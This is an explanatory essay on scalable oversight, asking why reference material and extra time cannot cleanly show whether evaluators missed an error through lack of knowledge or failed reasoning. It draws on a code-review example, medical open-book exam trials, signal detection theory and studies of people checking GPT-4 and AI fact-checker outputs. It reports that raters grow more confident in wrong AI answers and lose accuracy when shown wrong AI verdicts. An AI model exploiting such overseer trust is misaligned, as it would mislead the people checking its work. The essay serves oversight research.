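# Why reference material and extra time do not cleanly separate evaluators' knowledge gaps from their reasoning limits

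## What it means to ask why an evaluator missed an error

People and language models now check a great deal of the work that AI systems produce, including code, document summaries and answers to technical questions. An evaluator is the person or model that judges whether an output is correct, and a missed error is a real error in the output that the evaluator does not report. In AI safety, missed errors fall under scalable oversight. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper about what safety benchmarks measure, describes scalable oversight as the effort to supervise highly capable AI systems reliably even when human evaluators do not fully understand what those systems do.

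Many missed errors could be explained by either a knowledge deficit or a reasoning limit. A knowledge deficit means that the evaluator lacked a fact needed to see the error. A reasoning limit means that the evaluator had the facts but did not complete the inference that exposes it. To find out which explanation is right, researchers commonly give evaluators reference material (documents, a search tool, an expert to consult) or more time, and see whether they catch more errors. But each aid changes several things about how an evaluator works, so a change in the number of errors caught does not by itself identify the cause.

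### A timeout in the wrong unit

Suppose an AI system writes the function `fetch_order` below, which requests a customer's order from a server, and a human reviewer has to approve it.

```
# settings.py
MAX_WAIT = 30        # seconds

# checkout.py
def load_order(order_id):
    return fetch_order(order_id, MAX_WAIT)

# orders.py  (the AI system's contribution)
def fetch_order(order_id, timeout):
    return client.get("/orders/" + order_id, timeout=timeout)
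```

The timeout is how long the program waits for a reply before giving up. The settings file sets it to 30, intended as seconds, but the library behind `client.get` treats the number as milliseconds, so the program gives up after 30 milliseconds. Every test still passes on a developer's own machine, where a reply might take five milliseconds.

To catch this, the reviewer needs to know that the library counts in milliseconds. She also needs to trace the value back from `fetch_order` through `load_order` to the settings file, see that it is in seconds there, and notice the mismatch. A reviewer who knows the unit but reads only `fetch_order` sees something called `timeout` passed to a parameter called `timeout`, and approves it because of a reasoning limit. Another reviewer traces the 30 back to the settings file but has only used libraries that count in seconds, so he approves it because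 of a knowledge gap.

A reviewer who neither knows the unit nor traces the value is hard to classify. By the definition above she has a knowledge deficit, but either telling her the unit or giving her another half hour might not be enough for her to find the error. Telling her the unit might still help her trace the value, since someone who has just learned that the library counts in milliseconds has a reason to check where the number comes from. Another reviewer may have learned the unit years ago but be unable to recall it before he has to decide. So "why did the reviewer miss it?" need not have a single answer even when we know everything about the reviewer, and experimenters usually know much less than that.

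### From a helpful aid to a cause

An experimenter can change the working conditions and count how many reviewers find the error. She might have one group work closed-book, without reference material, and another open-book, with the library's documentation. Or she might give one group ten minutes and another forty. She would like to infer that the reviewers lacked knowledge if documentation raises the detection rate, and that they had stopped reasoning too early if extra time raises it. It is just as tempting to infer that knowledge was not the problem if documentation makes no difference.

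The answer matters because the remedies cost money and hardly overlap. If reviewers do not know the unit, their company can put the documentation into the review tool, send network code to people who know the library, or rename the parameter to `timeout_ms`. If they know the unit but do not trace the value, the company would do better to allow longer reviews, split large changes into small ones, or buy a program that follows values from file to file. Another half hour with the code would do little to help a reviewer who is sure that the library's timeout is in seconds.

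Medicine has long had a version of this argument, about diagnoses rather than code. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a common view that fast thinking allows cognitive biases and that doctors would make fewer errors if they slowed down. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* cites an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals that attributed only about 3% to knowledge deficits and the vast majority to flawed reasoning, such as overrating a clinical finding. In the example given, a patient with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disease, and a raised but stable white-cell count was wrongly diagnosed with sepsis. Other researchers put more weight on gaps in knowledge.

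This may not have been a failure of reasoning. A doctor who did not know how to read a stable raised count in a patient with that disease could have made the same mistake, and the case file might look identical. Critics of the retrospective studies argue that biases are hard to identify after the fact and that the literature may have underestimated knowledge deficits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree. The gap between this conclusion and the 3% estimate casts doubt on inferring causes from case files.

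Testing a remedy does not settle why an evaluator missed an error either. The same review finds that interventions aimed only at debiasing have had inconsistent benefit, and *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports a null result. That result is equally consistent with students lacking the knowledge to make reflection useful and with the reflection exercise being too weak to change how they reasoned.

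### Fat-handed manipulations

Philosophers of science call a manipulation fat-handed when it changes several variables although the experimenter meant to change only one. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that experiments on psychological causes are likely to be fat-handed because experimenters cannot adjust a single thought directly. They have to use instructions and other outside stimuli, which are seldom precise enough. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, give the example of making people feel a loss of control, which experimenters currently cannot do without also changing other states, such as motivation, attention or anxiety.

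Eronen accepts that an ordinary experiment can establish what an external cause, such as a drug or a set of teaching materials, does to people. The difficulty arises when the supposed cause is itself a state of mind. A well-run experiment can show whether access to the documentation raises the detection rate, because access is an external cause. It is harder to establish whether reviewers missed the error because they did not know the unit, since that depends on what they knew, and the documentation is only a tool for changing that.

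Documentation is meant to help a reviewer detect the error by telling her the unit, but it also affects detection in other ways. She spends minutes searching and reading it that she cannot spend tracing the value, and it affects her confidence, which influences how soon she stops looking. Extra time is meant to help by letting her trace the value further and find the clash. But it also gives her time to remember the unit, or look it up if she can, so it can improve detection by adding to her knowledge as well.

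The experimenter's inference is valid only if the manipulation affects error detection solely through the intended factor. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, lists this among the philosopher James Woodward's three conditions for an ideal intervention. Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, note that it is called the exclusion restriction in the statistics of instrumental variables. In their example, a change of diet meant to test how calories affect body mass index violates the restriction because it also changes vitamin intake, which affects the index too.

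The condition allows knowledge to affect the result indirectly. If the reviewer learns the unit and therefore traces the value more carefully, the experimenter may still count that as an effect of knowledge. The inference fails if the intervention also affects the result in a way that does not involve knowledge.

Documentation also does not determine what a reviewer knows, since some reviewers already knew the unit and others will never find the right page. Eronen calls such interventions soft, and adds that measurement problems make it hard to establish afterwards what an intervention changed. A null result is then ambiguous, because it may only mean that nobody found the sentence about milliseconds.

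### Why random assignment is not enough

If reviewers decide for themselves whether to open the documentation, careful reviewers may open it more often, and careful reviewers find more errors anyway. Assigning each reviewer by coin toss removes this bias, because the two groups will then be alike on average. Random assignment does not remove the extra arrows in the diagram, because they start from the documentation itself, and the group that gets the documentation gets all of its effects together.

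Write Δ for the difference in detection rates between the two randomised groups. In the simplest case, where the effects just add up,

Δ = (effect through knowledge) + (effect through searching and reading) + (effect through confidence).

The experiment measures Δ. More reviewers make the measurement more precise, but no number of reviewers splits it into its terms. Some terms may be negative, so Δ can be zero or worse even among reviewers who really did lack the fact, as a small numerical model of detection can confirm. (In the timeout case the effects would not simply add, because detection needs both the fact and the trace. That makes the split harder.)

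Dong discusses a medical example with the same structure. Suppose one trial reduces obesity through exercise and another reduces it through diet. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that mortality would be lower in the exercise trial, because exercise and diet have different side effects. Even with flawless randomisation, each trial would correctly estimate the effect of its own programme but not the effect of obesity.

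A company deciding whether to put this documentation into this review tool needs only to measure Δ, the effect of the whole programme. It needs the separate terms to draw conclusions about things it did not test, for instance that a training course would work as well as the documents did, or that its reviewers reason well and only lack facts. People usually want conclusions of this kind from such experiments.

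Dong takes a fairly relaxed view of fat-handedness, treating it as one more source of bias that researchers can sometimes remove. They can subtract the effect of exercise on mortality that doesn't go through obesity if other data show how large it is, or adjust for the variable on the unwanted route if they can measure it. Bailey and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting side effects, and comparing several manipulations whose side effects are likely to differ.

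Eronen and Bringmann are more pessimistic, and they cite as a warning the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that people can use up. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory, but a replication across many laboratories found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, close to zero. Even if the effect had been real, a task such as resisting cookies might have worsened people's later performance by lowering their motivation or annoying them, rather than by depleting self-control. When researchers finally tested one of the most widely used depletion tasks, in which people cross out letters according to complex rules, they found no evidence that it affected self-control.

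Eronen and Bringmann's pessimism seems to apply less to evaluator experiments, at least when they test knowledge. "Self-control" is a vague construct, but a one-line quiz can check whether a reviewer knows that a library counts in milliseconds. It is harder to think of an equally short check on whether the reviewer traced a value through three files, so claims about reasoning limits probably deserve more of that pessimism.

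### Both aids at once: the GPQA validators

In 2023 Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them so that a web search would not give the answer away. The set was intended partly for research on oversight, although answering an exam question is a different task from checking an AI system's work. *Safetywashing* quotes Rein and colleagues' view that the difficulty of the questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

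To confirm that the questions were difficult, Rein and colleagues had skilled people from outside each field attempt them with unrestricted web access and plenty of time. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these non-experts spent over 30 minutes on average and got 34% right. Experts, who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field, got 65%, or 74% after a correction for mistakes identified in retrospect. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. If everyone guessed at random whenever they could not work out the answer, the non-experts solved about 12% of the questions and the experts about 53%.

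Web access and half an hour were clearly not enough to bring the non-experts up to the level of specialists. They may have failed to find the facts they needed, or found them but been unable to put them together. They may also have spent most of the half hour reading pages that did not help. They all had both aids, so we can't tell from the 34% figure how much either one contributed.

Readers of GPQA disagree about what it tests. *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, holds that the questions test information retrieval. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond, as problems that demand deep, multi-step scientific reasoning. Questions qualified for Diamond if both expert annotators answered them correctly and most non-experts did not. This rule selects questions that specialists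 answer better than outsiders, regardless of whether the specialists' advantage comes from knowledge or reasoning.

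## How reference material adds searching, reading and integration work

A reviewer who checks `fetch_order` with the library's documentation open has to search and read as well as reason, as the GPQA non-experts did with web access.

### The steps of an open-book check

The extra work comes in roughly seven steps, and the reviewer can fail at any of them.

| Step | How it can fail | What the failure reflects |
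|---|---|---|
| Notice that a fact is missing | She assumes the timeout is in seconds and never opens the documentation | Mostly knowledge |
| Form a query | She searches for "timeout error" instead of "timeout units" | Knowledge of the field's terms, or search skill |
| Find the passage | The page gives the unit only in a footnote, or not at all | Neither |
| Judge its relevance | She reads about a different timeout setting and takes it for this one | Either |
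| Hold it in mind | She loses track of the unit while opening the third file | Hard to classify |
| Relate it to the output | She has read "milliseconds" and has seen "seconds" in the settings file, and does not connect them | Reasoning |
| Return to the review | She has used up her time and skips the remaining functions | Neither |

The search load is the time and attention she spends finding the right sentence. The integration load is the time and attention she then spends relating it to the code.

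Failure to hold a fact in mind is hard to classify. A reviewer who looked up the unit and then lost track of it had the fact but did not finish the inference, so strictly her failure is a reasoning limit. But if she had known the unit for years, she would probably not have lost track of it and might have traced the value without trouble.

Using documentation to test for missing knowledge is difficult because reviewers must first recognize that there is something to look up. A reviewer who has only used libraries that count in seconds sees no reason to check the unit, so the people who most need the sentence stating it may be the least likely to search for it. Someone who knows that libraries differ can look up the unit directly. ICE Blog's *#KeyLIMEpodcast 134*, a post on medical exams, makes the same point about doctors, who use what they remember to narrow the question they look up.

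Doctors often do not look things up even when they know they have a question. *Answering Physicians' Clinical Questions* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2005) reports that 48 generalist physicians asked 1,062 questions while seeing patients but pursued answers to only 585 (55%). The count excludes knowledge gaps that the physicians did not notice.

Those who do search run into obstacles that have little to do with what they know or how they think. *Obstacles to answering doctors' questions about patient care with evidence* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2002) lists 59 of them, based on a study of 23 doctors and two medical librarians. *Development of two shortened systematic review formats for clinicians* sorts these into obstacles in the doctor's circumstances, such as having no computer in the office, and obstacles in the document, such as a vaguely worded guideline. *Effectiveness of educational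 interventions for improving healthcare professionals' information literacy* adds a lack of skill in framing questions and searching databases. That skill is a kind of knowledge, but an experimenter testing whether reviewers know the unit would not want to count it.

The choice of tool can also affect how long the work takes. In *UpToDate versus DynaMed*, Bradley-Ridout, Nekolaichuk and colleagues (2021) had 57 medical residents in Toronto answer two clinical questions with each of two online references for doctors. The researchers had checked that both tools contained all the answers. Accuracy was nearly the same (1.35 and 1.36 correct out of 2), but the residents needed 304 seconds for the pair of questions with UpToDate and 459 with DynaMed. Nearly all of them had used UpToDate before and only 19% had used DynaMed, which probably explains much of the difference in time.

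The residents had up to ten minutes per question, which gave them enough time to use the slower tool. With a three-minute limit, they would have run out of time on some of the DynaMed searches. The resulting gap in scores might have looked like a difference in medical knowledge, even though the same residents gave both sets of answers.

### Split attention

Integration load has a longer research history than search load, mostly in education. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, starts from the observation that people can keep only a few new items in working memory at once. In *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991), Paul Chandler and Sweller compared teaching materials that kept a diagram and its text apart with materials that placed the text inside the diagram. Learners did better with the integrated version when neither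 the diagram nor the text made sense alone, but not when they could understand one without the other. Researchers call the added difficulty of having to combine separate sources the split-attention effect.

The timeout error meets the condition for split attention, since neither the documentation nor the settings file reveals it alone. A review tool that displayed "milliseconds" next to the parameter would give the reviewer the same fact with much less integration load than a browser tab would. Two experiments could therefore supply identical facts and find different detection rates because of the layout of the screen. (Chandler and Sweller measured learning rather than error detection, so applying their result to reviewers is an extrapolation, though a fairly short one.)

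### What access cost 825 physicians in time

*Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017) reports a direct measurement of the extra time in an exam for doctors. The study randomly assigned 825 physicians certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) to work either closed-book or with access to UpToDate, and with either the typical time or additional time. All took the same modified version of the exam that ABIM uses for maintenance of certification, the process by which doctors keep their certificates current. *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (I.M. Matters, 2017) adds that the exam had two modules of 60 questions, the additional time was 15 minutes, and the result did not count towards certification.

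Physicians in the closed-book condition averaged 79.2 seconds per question, and those in the open-book condition averaged 110.3, an increase of 39%. Lipner and colleagues assigned the conditions at random, so access to reference material must have caused the increase. Ahmed, Khayal and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education*, cite a systematic review that put the extra time for open-book exams at 10% to 60%, a range that includes this increase.

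The physicians opened UpToDate on 45% of the questions. If the other questions took them the usual 79 seconds, each question they looked up took about 69 seconds longer (31.1 ÷ 0.45). This rough figure combines the time spent searching, reading and relating the passage to the patient in the question.

The additional time was a weak manipulation. Kuehn (2017), who reported on the trial for Medscape, gives the limits as 2 hours and 2 hours 15 minutes. These must be limits for each module, since at 79.2 seconds a question even a closed-book physician would need 158 minutes for all 120 questions. In a module of 60 questions, closed-book physicians spent about 79 minutes and open-book physicians about 110. The closed-book groups left about 40 minutes of a two-hour module unused, so another 15 minutes can hardly have mattered to most of them. The open-book physicians were much closer to the limit,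 and only 54% of those who answered a survey afterwards said they had adequate time to look things up.

A design with two factors, each at two levels, does allow a comparison that a simple open-book experiment does not. Write S for the mean score in each condition. Then

interaction = (S[open, additional] − S[open, typical]) − (S[closed, additional] − S[closed, typical]).

A positive interaction would mean that extra time helped the open-book physicians more than the closed-book ones, as one would expect if searching had left them short of time. We could not tell from it whether they had, for example, read the questions more carefully or made ten more searches and picked up ten more facts. An interaction of zero would not show that the added work was harmless, because 15 extra minutes per module is only 15 seconds per question, less than half the time that access to UpToDate added.

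The trial also did not test which facts each physician already knew, and it had no condition in which physicians had to search but gained no useful knowledge. It was designed to find out whether an open-book exam would still work as an exam. The closest thing to a reported result on scores is ABIM's (2017) announcement that the open-book option would probably have minimal impact on the pass rate. A stable pass rate could mean that UpToDate helped very little, or that it helped a good deal but lost time cancelled much of the benefit.

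Differences in how much physicians look up in such studies are a poor measure of how much searching hinders them, because people who know less have more to look up. *An exploratory study into the effect of time-restricted internet access* cites several studies in which people who spent longer looking things up got lower scores, but that correlation would appear even if searching did no harm. The study's own data are more useful. Medical trainees had 30 minutes of internet access and changed, on average, only 8 of 150 answers, mostly on factual questions. That comes to nearly four minutes per changed answer, including the searches that led nowhere.

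### Higher scores and no time left

*Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification* (2018) compares the scores of 546 physicians who took a medical subspecialty's maintenance exam between 2013 and 2016, some with access to references and some without. After adjustment for physicians' initial certification exam scores, the average was 534.44 with references and 472.75 without. The gap of about 62 points is far larger than chance would produce, although access accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores.

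The study did not assign access to references at random. It adjusted for physicians' results when they first qualified, but they may have learned or forgotten different amounts since then, and their exams may have differed in difficulty. They may also have prepared differently. Kuehn reports that in the survey after Lipner and colleagues' trial, 43% of respondents said they would spend less time preparing for an open-book exam. If the physicians with references in the 2018 study did that, the gap understates how much references would have helped equally prepared people. The study concludes that references caused the increase, but it is safer to conclude that physicians with references outscored others with similar initial results, and that references are a plausible reason.

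The physicians with references were also 13.47 times more likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. If this is a ratio of probabilities rather than odds, at most about 7% of physicians without references could have finished that close to the limit. Lipner and colleagues' randomised result makes it plausible that the references caused the difference in pacing.

The 62-point gap is probably the gain from the references minus the loss from rushing. A physician who rushes the last five questions can lose marks on facts she has known for twenty years. The gap might have been larger with more time or disappeared with a stricter limit, even if the physicians had started with the same knowledge.

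### Does a single dimension rule out added load?

Lipner and colleagues concluded that the exam measured the same thing with or without UpToDate, because a single strong dimension accounted for the pattern of answers in both conditions. Rebecca Lipner said in ABIM's announcement that the exam "did not become solely a measure of physicians' information retrieval skills". The questions also discriminated slightly better between high and low ability with UpToDate (0.39) than without it (0.34). Ahmed and colleagues ask whether a similar finding was due to the reference material or to questions that demand more clinical reasoning. In the UpToDate trial, everyone answered the same questions, so their wording cannot explain the difference.

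This is decent evidence against the worry that an open-book exam would become a test of searching that had little to do with medicine. It is weak evidence about load, because an analysis of dimensions looks at which questions the same people tend to get right, and a burden that falls equally on everyone doesn't change that pattern. Suppose four physicians would score 60, 70, 80 and 90 if they had every fact they needed without searching, and that searching lowers each score by 8 points, to 52, 62, 72 and 82. Their order and the gaps between them stay the same, so the two sets of scores correlate perfectly even though every physician did worse.

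The work of searching, reading and integrating would show up as a second dimension in the scores only if it affected some physicians more than others for reasons unrelated to their medical ability. If good physicians also search quickly, the scores will not distinguish search skill from medical knowledge. The two may well go together, since Kuehn reports that the more skilled physicians seemed to gain more from the open book. We would also expect them to if noticing a gap and forming a query depend on existing knowledge.

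Lipner and colleagues' participants were all certified physicians, and an older study suggests that the result may not extend to beginners. *The Effect of Open- vs. Closed-Book Testing on Performance* compared practising paediatricians with medical students on a multiple-choice exam in paediatrics. Open-book and closed-book scores were highly correlated among the practitioners but only weakly correlated among the students. A student's closed-book score was therefore a poor guide to his open-book score, which makes it hard to argue that the two formats measured the same ability in students.

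### When the reader already knows

The paediatric study also found that the book raised the students' average score but made no significant difference to the practitioners'. This resembles what cognitive load theorists call expertise reversal. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Chandler and Sweller reviewed experiments in which guidance that helped beginners stopped helping more knowledgeable learners, and sometimes made them do worse. They argue that people who already know the material still have to process the guidance and reconcile it with what they know. The reviewer who already knows that the library counts in milliseconds might still read the page to be sure, learn nothing new, and have two minutes less to trace the value.

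The more skilled physicians in Lipner and colleagues' study do not fit this pattern, since they seemed to gain more than the less skilled ones. One possible reason is that they could choose when to use UpToDate. They didn't open it on more than half of the questions, and a physician who knew the answer could move on, whereas a learner in an instructional experiment usually gets the guidance whether or not they need it. Another is that "less skilled" meant something different in those experiments, since a weak certified internist knows far more medicine than a student. If choice is the explanation, an evaluator who receives ten pages of documents with the output is at more risk of expertise reversal than one who has a search box.

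### When the material supplies more than a fact

Reference material can also take over part of the reasoning. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, compared second-year medical students at Imperial College London who took an exam closed-book in 2019 with those who took it at home in 2020 and could freely use the internet. The researchers classified each question as testing either recall of a fact or understanding and application of a concept, and predicted that the internet would mainly help with recall. Scores rose from 73.0% to 88.7% on the recall questions and by nearly as much, from 70.4% to 84.4%, on the understanding questions.

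The comparison is limited because the two years had different students, only 16 of the 128 questions were the same, and nobody supervised the students at home. But if the pattern is real, it counts against treating open-book access as only a supply of facts. Many questions about understanding may depend on facts too, or the students may have found pages that explained the whole inference. The library's documentation might likewise warn that people often pass seconds by mistake, which would give the reviewer both the unit and most of the reasoning.

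A chatbot can do much more of this work than a manual can. In the trial reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which ran from November 2023 to April 2024, 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage five patients, using conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may have been a drawback, but the researchers suggest that it may also have been a useful pause in which physicians considered the patient more carefully.

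The researchers tried to separate GPT-4's effect from that of extra time by adjusting for time spent, and the advantage shrank only to 5.4 points. Each additional minute was associated with about 0.6 points, so two extra minutes would account for roughly that reduction. But the adjustment does not cleanly isolate GPT-4's effect, because GPT-4 itself changed how long physicians took, and physicians who spend longer on a case differ from those who do not. Longer answers also earned more points, and adjusting for length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points. The researchers propose that future trials include a group told to pause and reconsider without GPT-4.

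The extra minutes spent on each case also left less time for other cases. Physicians had an hour to finish as many of the five cases as they could, with quality taking priority, according to *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same trial. The final analysis included 178 completed cases from the GPT-4 group and 197 from the other, with 46 physicians in each. The main comparison counts only completed cases, so physicians' scores are not lowered by cases they never reached. A reviewer who worked this way might check each function more thoroughly but leave more functions unchecked.

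Giving physicians GPT-4 does not always add time. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports median times of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without, and the adjusted difference of 82 seconds could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 also did not measurably improve the physicians' scores in this trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trials' results could differ because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or how physicians used the tool.

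In the diagnostic trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 could in principle have obtained the answers from it, but they scored lower than it did alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases, against 76% for physicians who could consult it and 74% for those who could not. The researchers who ran the trial suggest that physicians prompted GPT-4 badly, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test these explanations.

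Prompting a chatbot badly would be a failure to form the query. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined this step using chat logs from two randomised trials. Some physicians pasted in the entire case, while others pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short queries as if into a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores, so how much of the case physicians entered does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The paper suggests studying next how physicians word their prompts, how actively they engage with the case and how they interpret the replies.

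## How search results and expert consultants change an evaluator's confidence

Reference material can make an evaluator more or less ready to object even if it gives her no new facts. Suppose the reviewer of `fetch_order` finds a clear page about timeouts that doesn't give the unit. She has learned nothing that bears on the error, but she may approve the code with less hesitation because she has checked the documentation. A page headed "Common timeout mistakes" might instead make her question every timeout she sees, including the correct ones.

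### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer scores a hit when she flags faulty code and raises a false alarm when she flags correct code. Psychologists use the two rates together to separate discrimination from threshold. Discrimination is how well she tells faulty code from correct code, and her threshold is how suspicious she has to be before she objects. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, every function makes her suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct functions and one, further up the scale, for faulty ones. The distance between the curves measures discrimination:

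d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If she lowers her threshold, both rates go up and d′ stays the same.

Here are some invented results for a reviewer who checks 100 faulty and 100 correct functions.

| Condition | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
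| Closed-book | 60 | 20 | 1.10 |
| Open-book, readier to object | 80 | 40 | 1.10 |
| Open-book, better discrimination | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |
| Open-book, better discrimination but more reluctant to object | 60 | 5 | 1.90 |

The evaluator's missed errors fall from 40 to 20 whether the documentation helps her tell good code from bad or only makes her readier to object. An experimenter who tests her only on faulty functions cannot distinguish these cases. In the last row, the documentation makes her much better at telling good code from bad, but she misses as many errors as she did without it, so the experimenter would conclude that it was useless.

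Overall accuracy does not solve the problem, because it depends on how common errors are. Suppose the documentation only makes the reviewer readier to object. With equal numbers of faulty and correct functions, she is right 70% of the time both closed-book and open-book. If only 20% of the functions were faulty, the same rates would give 76% closed-book and 64% open-book, and the documentation would seem to have made her worse.

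*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates in a study of an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Counting a 3 as an objection too would raise both rates. The researchers also report, using a measure that does not depend on this cutoff, that a planted error drew lower agreement than a correct score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

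The experts seldom changed their own scores afterwards, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it, but an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change her own score. Anyone who looked only at revisions would conclude that the experts hardly noticed the planted errors.

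### Twenty minutes of searching after an AI's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tracked people's beliefs before and after an online search. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers wrote or reworded them so that pasting one into a search engine would not turn up the answer.

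For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, which they had been told was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and set the slider again. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Participants set the slider a third time after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they could not use chatbots. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

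The final answers were 74% correct in the group without suggestions and 73% correct in the group with them. Copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%.

Searching seemed to help on average, since the odds participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled between the second and third settings. But this could have happened without participants getting better at telling GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. A participant who trusted GPT-4 more after every search would have moved towards the truth on 36 questions and away from it on 12, so her average would have improved.

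The 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong are therefore the important ones. Recchia and colleagues report that participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when it was wrong. They show this change in graphs but do not test it separately, so its direction is better supported than its size. They also plot accuracy on these questions but do not state the figure in the text. If participants answered 90% of the other questions correctly, their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they got only about 26% of these 12 right.

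Between the first and third settings, participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. The same could happen with the timeout. For example, the AI system might explain that `fetch_order` passes the configured timeout to `client.get`, which gives up when the time runs out. The reviewer can look up each part of that explanation and find that it is true, but still not learn the timeout's unit.

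The instructions may have encouraged this kind of checking, since the first 67 participants had to spend any leftover time verifying claims in GPT-4's answer. The researchers dropped that rule for the other 39 and paid them $15 for nearly every correct answer, but these participants still became more confident in wrong answers.

This is reasonable evidence that people can be more confident in a wrong answer after a search, but weaker evidence that the search is the cause. No group read GPT-4's answer and then spent 20 minutes thinking without the web, so some of the rise in confidence could have come from time alone. The web may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which would have misled even a careful, unbiased searcher.

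Nor is higher confidence a bad sign in general. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 people to judge news headlines and found that greater confidence in a particular judgment predicted greater accuracy. (Confidence in one's abilities in general predicted the opposite.)

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the questions using only search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the two main groups, but their scores were two to three times as spread out. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and recruited separately, so this is weak evidence, but the difference in spread, which the averages don't show, is what we would expect if GPT-4's answers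 moved the scores of both good and bad searchers towards 75%.

The suggestions for what to look up did not help. Participants who received them moved towards GPT-4's answer less than other participants did when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong, so they became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the list may have divided people's attention. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the later published version, limits its null results to the simple procedures and settings tested.

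### Evidence and verdicts

GPT-4 gave the freelancers a conclusion before they searched. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing people an AI system's evidence without its conclusion. Their raters judged whether a single sentence from a chatbot's response was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and given a verdict.

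On all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and people working without it were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers then used ten separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, to compare forms of help on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these. One group had no help from the fact-checker, and the other nine saw different selections from its output. In one of the nine, called debate, raters saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

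| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

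(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row. The paper itself reports a large and statistically significant drop.)

Raters who saw the quotations without a verdict did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the fact-checker was right but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. These effects mostly cancel out in the average. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not remove the loss.

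Quotations and verdicts help a reviewer in different ways. A reviewer who reads that the library's timeouts are in milliseconds still has to find out where the value of 30 came from and notice the conflict. If the tool returns "this timeout is wrong", she can report the error without doing either. Since she then needs neither the fact nor the inference, a higher detection rate wouldn't show which one she had lacked.

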